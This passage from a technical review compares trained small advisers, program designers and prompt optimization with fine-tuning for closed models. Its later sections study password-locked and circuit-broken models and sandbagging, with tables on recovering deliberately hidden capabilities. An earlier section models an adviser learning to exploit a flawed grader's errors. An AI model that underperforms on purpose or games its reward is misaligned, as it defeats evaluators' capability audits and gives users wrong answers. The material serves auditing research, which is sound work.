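| Guide after the first stage only | 81.1 | 76.7 | 84.2 |
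| Guide trained with the Advisor Models recipe | 84.6 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| Guide trained with ExecTune | 93.6 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.9 | 83.3 | 84.2 |

ExecTune beat the Advisor Models recipe on all three tests and raised the cheap closed models' scores above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. HumanEval is the best test of generalization because the guide trained only on KodCode. The Advisor Models recipe did worse there than the first stage alone, while the full ExecTune training did much better.

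The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the guide wasn't the weaker model on that test. The guide alone scored 73.4%, while the closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 70.9%. That is surprisingly low for school maths problems, especially since the guide has only 1.7 billion weights. Some of the 22.7-point gain may come from getting the closed model to work carefully or to put its answer in the expected format, which a well-written fixed prompt might also do.

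The comparison with Advisor Models isn't quite like for like either, because ExecTune had help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model that was given the correct solutions. One strategy the trained guide wrote for a new problem refers to what "the gold solution" uses. The guide wasn't given a solution to that problem, so it presumably picked up the phrase from its training examples.

Lingam and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the guided model can fall short of a stronger one. If α is the average executability, the expected shortfall on a task with one answer, scored from 0 to 1, is at most 2(1 − α). With α at 0.9, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points. The proof assumes that whenever the closed model succeeds in carrying out a strategy, it behaves exactly like the stronger model, so the bound is a reason to care about executability but doesn't predict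 accuracy.

### Tests on newer closed models

*AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested advisers on Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives average accuracy on 320 tasks from BFCL-v3, a benchmark in which models must call the right software tools over several turns. All the small advisers were Qwen3 8B.

| Method | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 57.8 | 54.9 |
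| GEPA | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| Untrained small adviser | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| The closed model advising itself | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Small adviser trained with GRPO | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Small adviser trained with AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

The pattern from the original experiments holds, but the differences are smaller. Untrained advisers again lowered scores slightly. Advisers trained with GRPO added about four points and beat GEPA by 2.0 points with Gemini and 0.9 with Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did better advising itself than with a GRPO-trained adviser. As with Aligner, anyone considering a small helper model should check what a second call to the strong model would achieve.

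AdviSD improves on GRPO by learning from specific mistakes. After a failed task, another model reads the record and suggests better advice for particular turns. Many of these suggestions concern advice that made no difference. For example, if the strong model already searches for flights correctly, it won't benefit from more detailed advice about searching, and training the advisor to give that detail may distort its advice elsewhere.

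To find the advice that mattered, the adviser scores the strong model's recorded response twice, with and without the advice in the context:

c = average log-probability per token with the advice − average log-probability per token without it

A value of c far from zero, whether positive or negative, suggests the advice affected the response. The adviser learns from suggestions about these turns, and about turns where it gave no advice but should have. The log-probabilities come from the adviser, so the closed model doesn't have to supply any. Choosing the same number of turns at random gave only 62.9 and 60.6, so the selection seems to matter.

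Some of the gains carried over to four other benchmarks without retraining, with average scores rising by 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.6 with Claude. The prompts GEPA had written for BFCL-v3 lowered both averages by 2.2 points, which supports the concern that a detailed fixed prompt can be too specific.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) uses a simpler method, without reinforcement learning. A teacher model reads graded answers and writes the advice that would have helped, and an eight-billion-parameter adviser is then fine-tuned to produce such advice from the question alone. On 220 financial research questions, the adviser raised the score of an agent built by Koyluoglu's company, Samaya AI, from 52.9% to 56.6%. The agent's own high-effort setting scored 56.0%, and the advised version cost 37% less per question than that setting. The high-effort setting is the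 right comparison for a customer deciding whether to use an adviser, and the adviser's main benefit over it was the lower cost.

### A weak adviser with a reliable reward

The adviser has seven billion weights and is far less capable than GPT-5, which it appears to direct successfully. In the main experiments, the adviser's reward comes from correct answers, so this isn't weak supervision in the sense that Burns and colleagues studied.

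These methods train a weak adviser with a strong training signal. The tax task compares each answer with the correct amount, Kalamang uses reference translations, and the coding task depends on whether the problem was fixed. In the preference tasks, the experimenters set the preferences, so they knew what each person wanted. ExecTune uses correct maths answers and unit tests, and Sayana and colleagues also score answers against the truth.

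These results show that a small model can learn what advice helps a stronger model, provided someone can check the stronger model's answers. This is useful for a company with a few hundred solved cases, although the company should first try putting some of those cases in the prompt. The results don't show what would happen if nobody could check the answers, which is the situation weak-to-strong research is meant to prepare for.

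Two of the preference tasks come closest to testing an unreliable reward. GPT-5 mini judged whether a review had the right reading level, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether a maths solution suited a particular learner. These judges can make mistakes, but they had access to the true preference and their task was fairly easy. The same judges also graded the final tests, so the scores couldn't show whether the adviser had learned to exploit their mistakes.

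Random mistakes in the reward would probably slow training without changing its direction. Suppose one kind of advice leads to right answers 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and a grader gets 20% of its verdicts wrong at random. The average rewards are then 0.56 and 0.44. The better advice still gets a higher reward on average, but the difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12, so the adviser needs more attempts to detect it.

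Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose instead that the grader recognizes every right answer but also accepts some wrong ones, especially if they sound confident:

| Advice | Right answers | Wrong answers the grader accepts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check each step" | 60% | 10% of them | 0.64 |
| "Explain your answer confidently" | 40% | 50% of them | 0.70 |

GRPO would train the adviser to give the second kind of advice, and accuracy would fall from 60% to 40% while the reward rose. Best-of-N has a similar weakness when its scorer is poor, but a user can limit the damage by taking fewer samples. An adviser trained on a poor reward would steer the closed model toward persuasive wrong answers every time.

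Researchers could use the tasks they already have to measure how much of the gain depends on a reliable reward. They would train one adviser on a weak model's grades and another on correct answers, then score both against correct answers and compare the results.

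## Weak-for-Strong Harnessing, which trains a small model to plan the closed one's steps

Weak-for-Strong Harnessing trains a small model to write a program that calls the strong model several times and combines the results. This requires only black-box access to the strong model. The small model writes one program for a whole task, such as school maths problems, and the user runs it on every question, whereas the advisers trained by Asawa and colleagues write new advice for each input. In *Weak-for-Strong*, Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model with seven billion weights, to write these programs.

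### How the designer improves a program

Each program is a Python function that takes a question and returns an answer. Nie and colleagues fixed only that interface and supplied a few helper functions, for example to call the strong model or run code. The designer decides on the prompts, the number of calls and the way to combine the answers. A round goes as follows:

1. The designer reads the state, which contains the instructions, a description of the task, and earlier programs with their results.
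2. It takes an action by writing a short analysis and then a new program.
3. The system tries the program on one question. If the program crashes, the designer sees the error message and has up to three attempts to fix it.
4. The system runs the program on validation questions. It adds the accuracy to the state, along with some of the questions the program got wrong and their correct answers.

The reward is 1 if the new program is more accurate than every earlier one, 0.5 if it beats the previous one but not all the earlier ones, and 0 otherwise. If four programs score 60%, 66%, 63% and 65%, the last three get rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5.

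To collect training data, the team sampled five candidate programs per round. Only the most accurate one entered the state for the next round, but the others also became training examples, apart from some very bad ones. For the main experiment, this produced 212 short sequences of one or two rounds. The designer then learned by reward-weighted regression, which is supervised fine-tuning that gives more weight to examples with higher rewards. The weight is exp(reward / 0.4), so a program that set a new record counts about 12 times as much as one that earned nothing. (The paper's formula adds this weight to the log-probability instead of multiplying by it. Adding it would have no effect on training, so this is presumably a misprint.)

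As with Advisor Models, this isn't weak supervision, because the feedback relies on correct answers throughout. The designer doesn't need many answers, since the validation sets contained 33 to 128 questions. But at 60% accuracy, a score on 128 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points, so some of the rewards must have gone to programs that scored well by chance. Nie and colleagues didn't test the method with answers from a weak model.

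### One program, call by call

The designer's program for GSM Hard, a version of the GSM8K maths problems with much larger numbers, works like this:

1. It asks the strong model, in the role of a Python programmer, for five separate pieces of code that solve the problem.
2. It runs each piece of code and collects the resulting numbers, skipping any code that crashes.
3. It returns the most common number.
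4. If none of the code works, it makes one more call and asks the strong model to solve the problem in words.

*Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a GSM Hard problem as an example. A class of 5,915,126 students starts with ten pencils each, uses a fifth of them, and has only a third of the rest left by the end of the year. The benchmark's answer is 15,773,669.33, so code that rounds down to whole pencils is wrong. The designer's prompt for this benchmark tells the strong model to return a number that can have a decimal part. A designer could easily learn such a rule by comparing wrong answers with the correct ones.

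### Results on eleven benchmarks

The table gives scores with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model. The designer was trained on the first five benchmarks but not the last two. AFlow is a rival method in which GPT-4o designs the programs without training.

| Benchmark | One step-by-step answer | Voting over five answers | AFlow | Untrained designer | Trained designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 78.5 | 84.2 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
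| MMLU Pro (academic knowledge) | 56.6 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 72.4 | 74.2 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| GSM Hard | 39.5 | 45.0 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 76.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 56.9 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.7 | 39.4 | 42.0 | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 88.8 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 95.4 |

The paper's main claim is that the method beats the strongest baseline by 2.9% to 24.6%. These figures are percentage-point margins over AFlow, which isn't always the strongest baseline. Against the strongest baseline on each benchmark, the margins range from 1.4 to 24.1 points. Some margins amount to only a few questions. On HumanEval, for example, the lead over AFlow is about four problems out of 131.

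Training the designer raised scores by an average of 5.1 points across seven benchmarks. The gain was 16 points on GSM Hard and averaged 3.3 points on the other six. Even without training, the designer beat AFlow on six of the seven.

In a second experiment, the designer trained on two sets of maths problems with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the strong model. On three other maths benchmarks it scored 86.5% (GSM8K), 61.8% (GSM Hard) and 84.2% (SVAMP, which has simpler word problems). The best alternatives scored 76.8%, 40.6% and 82.8%.

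The 48-point gain on GSM8K is measured against an implausibly low baseline, a single step-by-step answer that scored only 38.5%. Li and colleagues got 80.9% from GPT-3.5-Turbo by putting three solved examples in the prompt, and Sun and colleagues reported 67.5% for the untouched model. Measured against Li and colleagues' result, the gain would be about six points.

There is no useful ceiling either. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the validation questions, but the fine-tuned model scored below ordinary step-by-step prompting on three of the seven benchmarks, probably because it had so few training examples. The gap-closed and PGR metrics would not mean much here.

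### Transfer and cost

GPQA and HumanEval were "unseen" only in the sense that the designer wasn't trained on them. It still had ten rounds of feedback on validation questions from each. A stricter test ran a finished program on a new benchmark without any further design. With GPT-4o-mini, a program designed for MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 87.7% to 96.4%, and one designed for MMLU Pro raised the GPQA score from 39.1% to 44.4%.

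Programs designed for GPT-4o-mini also worked with stronger models. GPT-4o improved from 75.9% to 90.9% on MBPP and from 55.0% to 77.6% on GSM Hard, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made similar gains. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge not using reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. A model that already checks its own work at length would probably gain less.

Training took one GPU hour. Designing a program for HumanEval then took 33 minutes, compared with 61 for AFlow. The total cost, including the final test, was $0.90, compared with $1.30 for AFlow. The $0.90 excludes the API calls for collecting training data, which cost $10 to $20 per benchmark, or $50 to $100 for all five. The finished program also cost more to run than AFlow's, at $0.50 compared with $0.30.

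### How much comes from extra calls

All the programs that Nie and colleagues published sample several responses from the strong model, so a fair baseline would sample the same number from it without a designer. The paper doesn't match these numbers, since its voting baseline uses five answers per question and the MMLU Pro program uses up to 30 responses.

More votes can help a lot on a single question. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 15 is right 79% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong, so the average gain is smaller. Across the seven benchmarks, voting over five answers scored 2.8 points higher than a single answer, while the designer's programs scored 12.9 points higher, so simple voting accounts for roughly a fifth of the programs'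 improvement.

The published programs suggest where the rest comes from:

| Benchmark | What the program does | Main difference from the voting baseline | Lead over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Gets five answers, then has the strong model pick the most common | Wording of the prompt | 3.3 |
| MATH | Gets five answers and takes a majority vote | Wording and answer format | 4.9 |
| MMLU Pro | Gets 15 answers from three "experts", revises each one, then votes | Up to 30 responses instead of 5 | 6.8 |
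| MBPP | Gets three pieces of code and runs each on public tests | Access to tests | 12.6 |
| GSM Hard | Gets five pieces of code, runs them and takes a majority vote | Python does the arithmetic | 31.6 |

On DROP and MATH, the designer came up with nearly the same method as the voting baseline, using the same number of calls, so its lead there must come from better instructions, cleaner handling of the answers, or chance. For example, the DROP prompt asks for "3" instead of "three", which matters because the benchmark scores answers by their overlap with a reference text.

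On MMLU Pro, it's impossible to tell how much the experts and revisions contribute without a baseline that votes over 30 answers.

The two largest leads come from tools. On GSM Hard, Li and colleagues tested a much simpler method in which the strong model sees three solved examples and then writes a single piece of code. It scored 74.8% with GPT-4o-mini and 63.8% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 76.6% and 61.8% for the designer's programs. The test questions and prompts may differ, but one call and a Python interpreter seem enough for nearly all of the gain. Once they could run code, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored within two points of one another, which also suggests that arithmetic was the main obstacle.

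So the designer mostly rediscovers standard techniques and chooses among them. That work is still useful, and the trained designer did it better than GPT-4o on the two maths benchmarks where Nie and colleagues compared them. But a user who can write a short script should first try setting up voting, code execution and tests by hand.

It is also unclear how much the designer gains from revising its work. When Nie and colleagues tested ADAS, a method that uses GPT-4o as the designer, 30 rounds of revision produced nothing better than the best of 30 independent attempts. They report steadier progress from their own designer, but no comparison with independent attempts.

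### Matryoshka Pilot

In Matryoshka Pilot (NeurIPS 2025), the small model writes a separate plan for each question. In maths, Llama 3 8B splits the question into smaller ones, and the strong model writes code that answers them in order.

Llama first learned to imitate 216 plans taken from GPT-3.5's solutions. It then wrote plans for about 7,500 training problems, and the strong model tried to carry them out. A plan counted as good if the final answer was correct, so this method relies on correct answers too. Direct preference optimization then trained Llama to favour good plans over bad ones for the same problem.

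| Method | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | GSM Hard, GPT-3.5 | GSM Hard, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answer | 80.9 | 93.2 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| One piece of code | 80.2 | 92.0 | 63.8 | 74.8 |
| Code, with repairs after crashes | 86.4 | 94.3 | 70.1 | 77.4 |
| Strong model plans for itself | 89.6 | 94.8 | 73.4 | 79.1 |
| Untrained Llama plans | 89.6 | 95.4 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Trained Llama plans | 93.1 | 96.4 | 76.1 | 80.1 |

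Most of the improvement comes from having a plan and running code. The strong model's own plans were about as good as the untrained small model's, and training the small model added 1.0 to 3.5 points. When Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5 7B as the planner instead, GPT-3.5 scored 93.2% on GSM8K before they trained the planner and 93.6% after.

The comparison with the simpler methods may also be unfair. According to the paper's appendix, the system tries again during testing if the code doesn't produce "the expected answer", with up to six repairs and then a new plan. In the pencil problem, the first answer was wrong, and the small model then wrote a second plan that led to the right one. If the system used the answer key to decide when to retry, its accuracy is inflated, because a real user wouldn't know which answers were wrong. The repair baseline retried only when its code failed to run.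 (The second piece of code in the pencil example, as printed, would also give the original wrong answer, so the example isn't reliable evidence of how the retries work.)

Li and colleagues compared Matryoshka Pilot with a vote over eight answers per question. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, voting scored 81.3% and cost $4.95, while Matryoshka Pilot scored 93.1% and cost $1.74. Voting was barely better than a single answer, so extra calls alone don't explain this result. A vote over eight pieces of code would have been a harder baseline to beat.

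The gains were smaller on personalization, where the small model summarized a user's history for GPT-4o-mini. When guessing which of two papers an author would cite, GPT-4o-mini was 64.0% accurate with the summaries and 63.2% accurate with four relevant items from the author's history in the prompt.

The best evidence for trained planning comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. One task was to examine a book with a desk lamp. The untrained Llama's plan left out turning on the lamp, and GPT-3.5 tried an "examine" command that didn't exist. The trained Llama's plan included that step, and GPT-3.5 completed the task. Training raised the number of successes from 109 to 129 out of 134 tasks. AdaPlanner, in which GPT-3.5 makes and revises its own plans, succeeded on 118. The trained system's success rate was above 95% even without retries. Collecting the training data for these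 tasks cost about $282 in API calls.

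## Prompting compared with fine-tuning in controlled tests

Prompting and fine-tuning the same model on the same task is one way to measure how much performance is lost without access to the weights. Burns and colleagues did this on seven of their language tasks, with models ranging from GPT-4 down to one pretrained with about a hundred-thousandth of its compute. Prompting did badly on the smaller models but nearly matched fine-tuning on the largest.

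### Weak labels in the prompt

Using correct labels, Burns and colleagues first compared fine-tuning with zero-shot prompting, which gives no solved examples, and five-shot prompting, which gives five. Both kinds of prompting gave poor accuracy at most model sizes but improved sharply near the largest sizes. For the largest models, five-shot prompting worked about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

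The team then had a weak model label the five examples. This lowered accuracy, though less when the weak model was better. With smaller students, prompting did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, but with the largest students it did as well or better. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still usually beat prompting. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the values, so the exact gaps are unavailable.

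For a model as capable as GPT-4, an outsider who can only write prompts may lose very little on tasks like these. Hosted fine-tuning wouldn't have helped much, because the method that beat prompting needs control over the loss. The maths results of Yang, Ma and Liu also favour prompting, since four weak examples in the prompt beat fine-tuning on thousands.

The comparison could be biased in either direction. The OpenAI team conjectured that familiar benchmarks may favour prompting. But it doesn't report searching for better prompts, which might have raised the prompting scores.

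### Locking a capability behind a password

When a model fails a task even after fine-tuning, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the training didn't bring it out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities they knew the models had.

They fine-tuned each model on two kinds of examples. Where the prompt contained a password, the target was a good answer. Where it didn't, the target was an answer from a much weaker model. One seven-billion-weight coding model, for example, learned to write code about as badly as a model with one billion weights unless it saw the password. The team then tried to recover the hidden ability by further training, without using the password:

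| Training signal | How much of the ability came back |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations of code or maths | Most of it, often from a single demonstration |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model | Enough to beat Llama 7B, but often far from all of it |
| A reward for correct answers, with no demonstrations | Most of it for code, much less for maths |

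The third row covers weak-to-strong training with a known ceiling, and its result is not very reassuring. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. A test like that could miss a lot of what the newer model can do.

The maths result in the last row arose because reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that occur, and the locked model was imitating a small model that hardly ever solved competition problems.

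Training on good demonstrations from one area of maths also unlocked the others, and unlocking often spread between areas even when each had its own password. This is encouraging for auditors, who may have demonstrations for only part of what they want to test. However, training on a subject that the team had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

### Prompting the locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their password-locked models are a poor test of prompting, because they did not specifically try to make the locks resist clever prompts. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning and added a tougher lock, circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activations when the password is missing. Prompting recovered the hidden ability from models with either lock on multiple-choice questions, but on code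 generation only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, later tested several methods on Mistral models with the same two kinds of lock. Prefill means writing the opening of the model's answer for it. The fine-tuning scores are averages over five runs, each with a few correct demonstrations.

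| Method | Password, base model | Password, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five correct examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

Prompting clearly beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models, possibly because fine-tuning had only a few examples to learn from. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to unlock multiple-choice answers, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

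The results for the circuit-broken base model are the most relevant to closed APIs. Prefill and full fine-tuning both brought its accuracy to around 60%, while five examples in the prompt left it below 27%. Many of the newest closed models don't allow prefill, so an outsider limited to ordinary prompts could easily conclude that such a model lacked the ability.

### Models instructed to do badly

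Niyigaba and colleagues also tested ordinary models whose prompts gave them a reason to underperform and told them to do so. This is a simple version of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. These are the scores on MMLU, where guessing would get about 25%:

| Model | Instructed to do badly | Prefill | Five correct examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
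| Mistral 24B | 24.3 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 57.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.3 | 42.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 27.8 | 20.0 | 74.5 | Not tested |

The disadvantage of lacking access to the weights varied widely between models. For Llama, fine-tuning scored nearly 47 points higher than the better of the two prompting methods. For Qwen, prompting with five examples scored higher on average than both kinds of fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning results were erratic, with a standard deviation of 19 points for full fine-tuning.

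Correct examples lowered Mistral's accuracy from 24.3% to 15.6%, perhaps because they made it clearer which answers to avoid. A score that far below guessing is evidence that the model can identify many of the right answers. An auditor can notice this from text alone, but would not have this evidence if the model answered at random.

In these tests, the instruction to do badly was in the prompt, so anyone could fix the problem by deleting it. The results are more relevant to an auditor who suspects that a model learned during training to underperform, since there would then be no instruction to delete.

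### How much hidden capabilities resemble unused ones

Most unused abilities aren't locked, and a model may perform below its best because the prompt is vague or contains something irrelevant. Greenblatt and colleagues cite evidence that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They used artificial locks because researchers know of only a few natural cases of unused abilities.

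The artificial cases probably make fine-tuning look more effective than it would be in natural ones. Before locking a model, the team usually trained it to do the task especially well, so the good behaviour was easy to recover. The lock could also be a simple rule based on whether the password was present, whereas natural failures may depend on context in complicated ways.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested one of these worries with very small models that applied a sequence of functions to numbers. Some models learned the lock from the start of training, and others learned it only after learning the task. The first group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small.

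For prompting, the bias could go the other way, making it look less effective than it would be on an ordinary commercial model. The locks in these experiments came from training that taught the models to answer badly without the password. In the multiple-choice task, Greenblatt and colleagues included a correct solved example in every locked prompt, so the model learned to answer badly despite seeing one. An ordinary commercial model has no such training, so a good example should have more effect.

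These experiments also can't represent abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out but no prompt would. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, the prompt can ask for a professional translation but can't include a French–English dictionary. A password-locked model always has such a prompt, because including the password brings out the hidden ability. A closed model may have abilities that no prompt would bring out, and experiments on password-locked models can't show how common those are.

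### Whether prompt gains shrink on larger models

Prompt optimization searches automatically for better instructions. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs*, tested three such methods on sentiment classification, news classification, summarization and sentence simplification. On a five-way sentiment task, the best-known of their results, one method improved accuracy by these amounts relative to the starting score:

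| Model | Relative improvement |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) | 1.1% |

For DeepSeek V3, this means a rise from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more correct answers out of 500. Average gains across the three methods ranged from 0.8% to 1.1% on the four tasks for DeepSeek V3, and from 0.9% to 2.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Many of these gains are too small to distinguish from noise. For example, Gemini's starting score on the sentiment task varied by two points between the three methods, but none of them improved it by more than 0.6 points.

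The wording of the optimized prompts helps explain the small gains. The original news prompt used the phrase "the category of the text", and the optimized ones mostly reworded this, for example as "main topic". Zhou, Wu and colleagues suggest that a small model benefits from a prompt that identifies the text as a news article, while a large one can recognize a news article without this help.

The study concludes that prompt optimization becomes less effective as models grow. That seems right for simple tasks that the original prompt already explains. But it doesn't compare prompting with fine-tuning, so it can't show that closed weights become a bigger handicap as models grow. If fine-tuning would also have added only half a point, the larger models had little left to gain. The study also left out reasoning models.

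On more complicated tasks, better prompts can still help a lot. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues used GEPA to optimize prompts for six tasks. The average score rose by 9.6 points for Qwen3 8B and by 12.2 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model that started nearly eight points higher. Prompts that GEPA optimized using only Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, so a user could do most of the search on a cheap open model. The search relied on correct answers and other reliable feedback, so this is not weak supervision.

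### Prompt optimization and reinforcement learning

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO, which allows a direct comparison on one model:

| Task | Original prompt | GEPA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 62.3 | 43.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| PUPA (getting help from another model without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 91.9 | 86.7 |
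| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 38.6 | 35.9 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 38.0 |

Prompting scored higher than fine-tuning on every task except competition maths. But GRPO, the fine-tuning method, improved the model by only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts. That is suspiciously little, so GRPO's scores may be well below what fine-tuning could achieve. GEPA, the prompting method, also had the advantage of written feedback, while GRPO received only a score.

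Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, are less optimistic about prompts, even though GEPA's lead author is also a joint first author of this paper. They write that prompt optimization alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. Their own method alternates between the two, using GEPA for the prompts and reinforcement learning for the weights. On a harder version of HoVer, again with Qwen3 8B, they separated the two contributions:

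| Weights | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Optimized | 10.6% |
| Trained | Original | 11.6% |
| Trained | Optimized | 21.2% |

The prompt and the weights contributed about equally, and neither did nearly as well alone as the two did together. The test probably understates what each could do alone, because it separated weights and prompts that had developed together. Reinforcement learning without prompt optimization was projected to reach about 17%, based on a curve the team fitted to its results.

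In maths, nearly all the improvement came from fine-tuning, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this partly to their starting model, which was worse at following instructions. Commercial models follow instructions much better, so fine-tuning may not account for the same share of the improvement in them.

Prompts can also help reinforcement learning get started. On a puzzle about finding a path through a network, ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress for 250 steps because the model hardly ever succeeded. With prompt optimization, progress began around step 50. The new prompts drew on written feedback about where each path had failed, and they produced a few successes for the training to reinforce.

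### When a prompt should be enough

HotpotQA is a task where a better prompt can produce most of the improvement. The system searches for documents, summarizes what it finds, and then writes a second search query. The original prompt told the model only to write this query from the question and the summary. GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini explained that the second search should look for whatever the first had missed. For example, if the question asks for an album and the summary describes a song, the query should target the album. The model could already write such a query, but the original prompt hadn't explained the query's purpose.

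Competition maths is different because the request is already clear. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, compared AIME problems with IFBench, using a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Optimizing the prompt improved results on IFBench but not on AIME. To explain why, they split the variation in prompts' measured scores into two parts. If N prompts each get M attempts at a question, and prompt n succeeds with probability p_n, the expected variance of the scores is:

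(N − 1)/N² · Σ p_n(1 − p_n)/M + (1/N) · Σ (p_n − p̄)²

Here p̄ is the average of the success probabilities. The first term is the variance from luck, since the same prompt can lead to a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. The second is the variance from real differences between the prompts. Suppose two prompts succeed 20% and 90% of the time. With one attempt each, the real difference contributes about twice as much variance as luck does, so the better prompt is fairly easy to find. If they succeed 50% and 60% of the time, luck contributes 49 times as much as the real difference, and finding the better prompt takes many more attempts.

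Adding maths problems can make it harder to find a better prompt, because a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt with another, which brings the prompts' average scores closer together. Gao and colleagues therefore optimized a prompt on just two AIME problems, chosen because their results depended heavily on the prompt. The resulting prompt improved performance on other reasoning benchmarks and also worked with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. So when prompt optimization fails, a better prompt may still exist.

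A prompt is less suitable when the model needs many separate lessons. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA on a series of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 195, mostly through advice about individual tasks, and the version from the first set of tasks hurt performance on the next. The advice didn't capture a skill that applied to new cases. Length wasn't the problem, since current models can read far more than 195 lines. Fine-tuning on enough varied cases might teach such a skill, although it can also overfit.

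Users of a closed model can often find out whether a better prompt would help or whether they would need fine-tuning to improve. They could write several quite different prompts, some with instructions and some with examples, and run each one many times on questions with known answers. Large differences between the prompts' scores would suggest that further searching is worthwhile. If every prompt gets about the same mediocre score, they could prompt and fine-tune an open model of similar ability on the same task. A large gain from fine-tuning there would suggest that fine-tuning would improve the closed model too, though the results from Llama and Qwen show how much the gain can differ between models.
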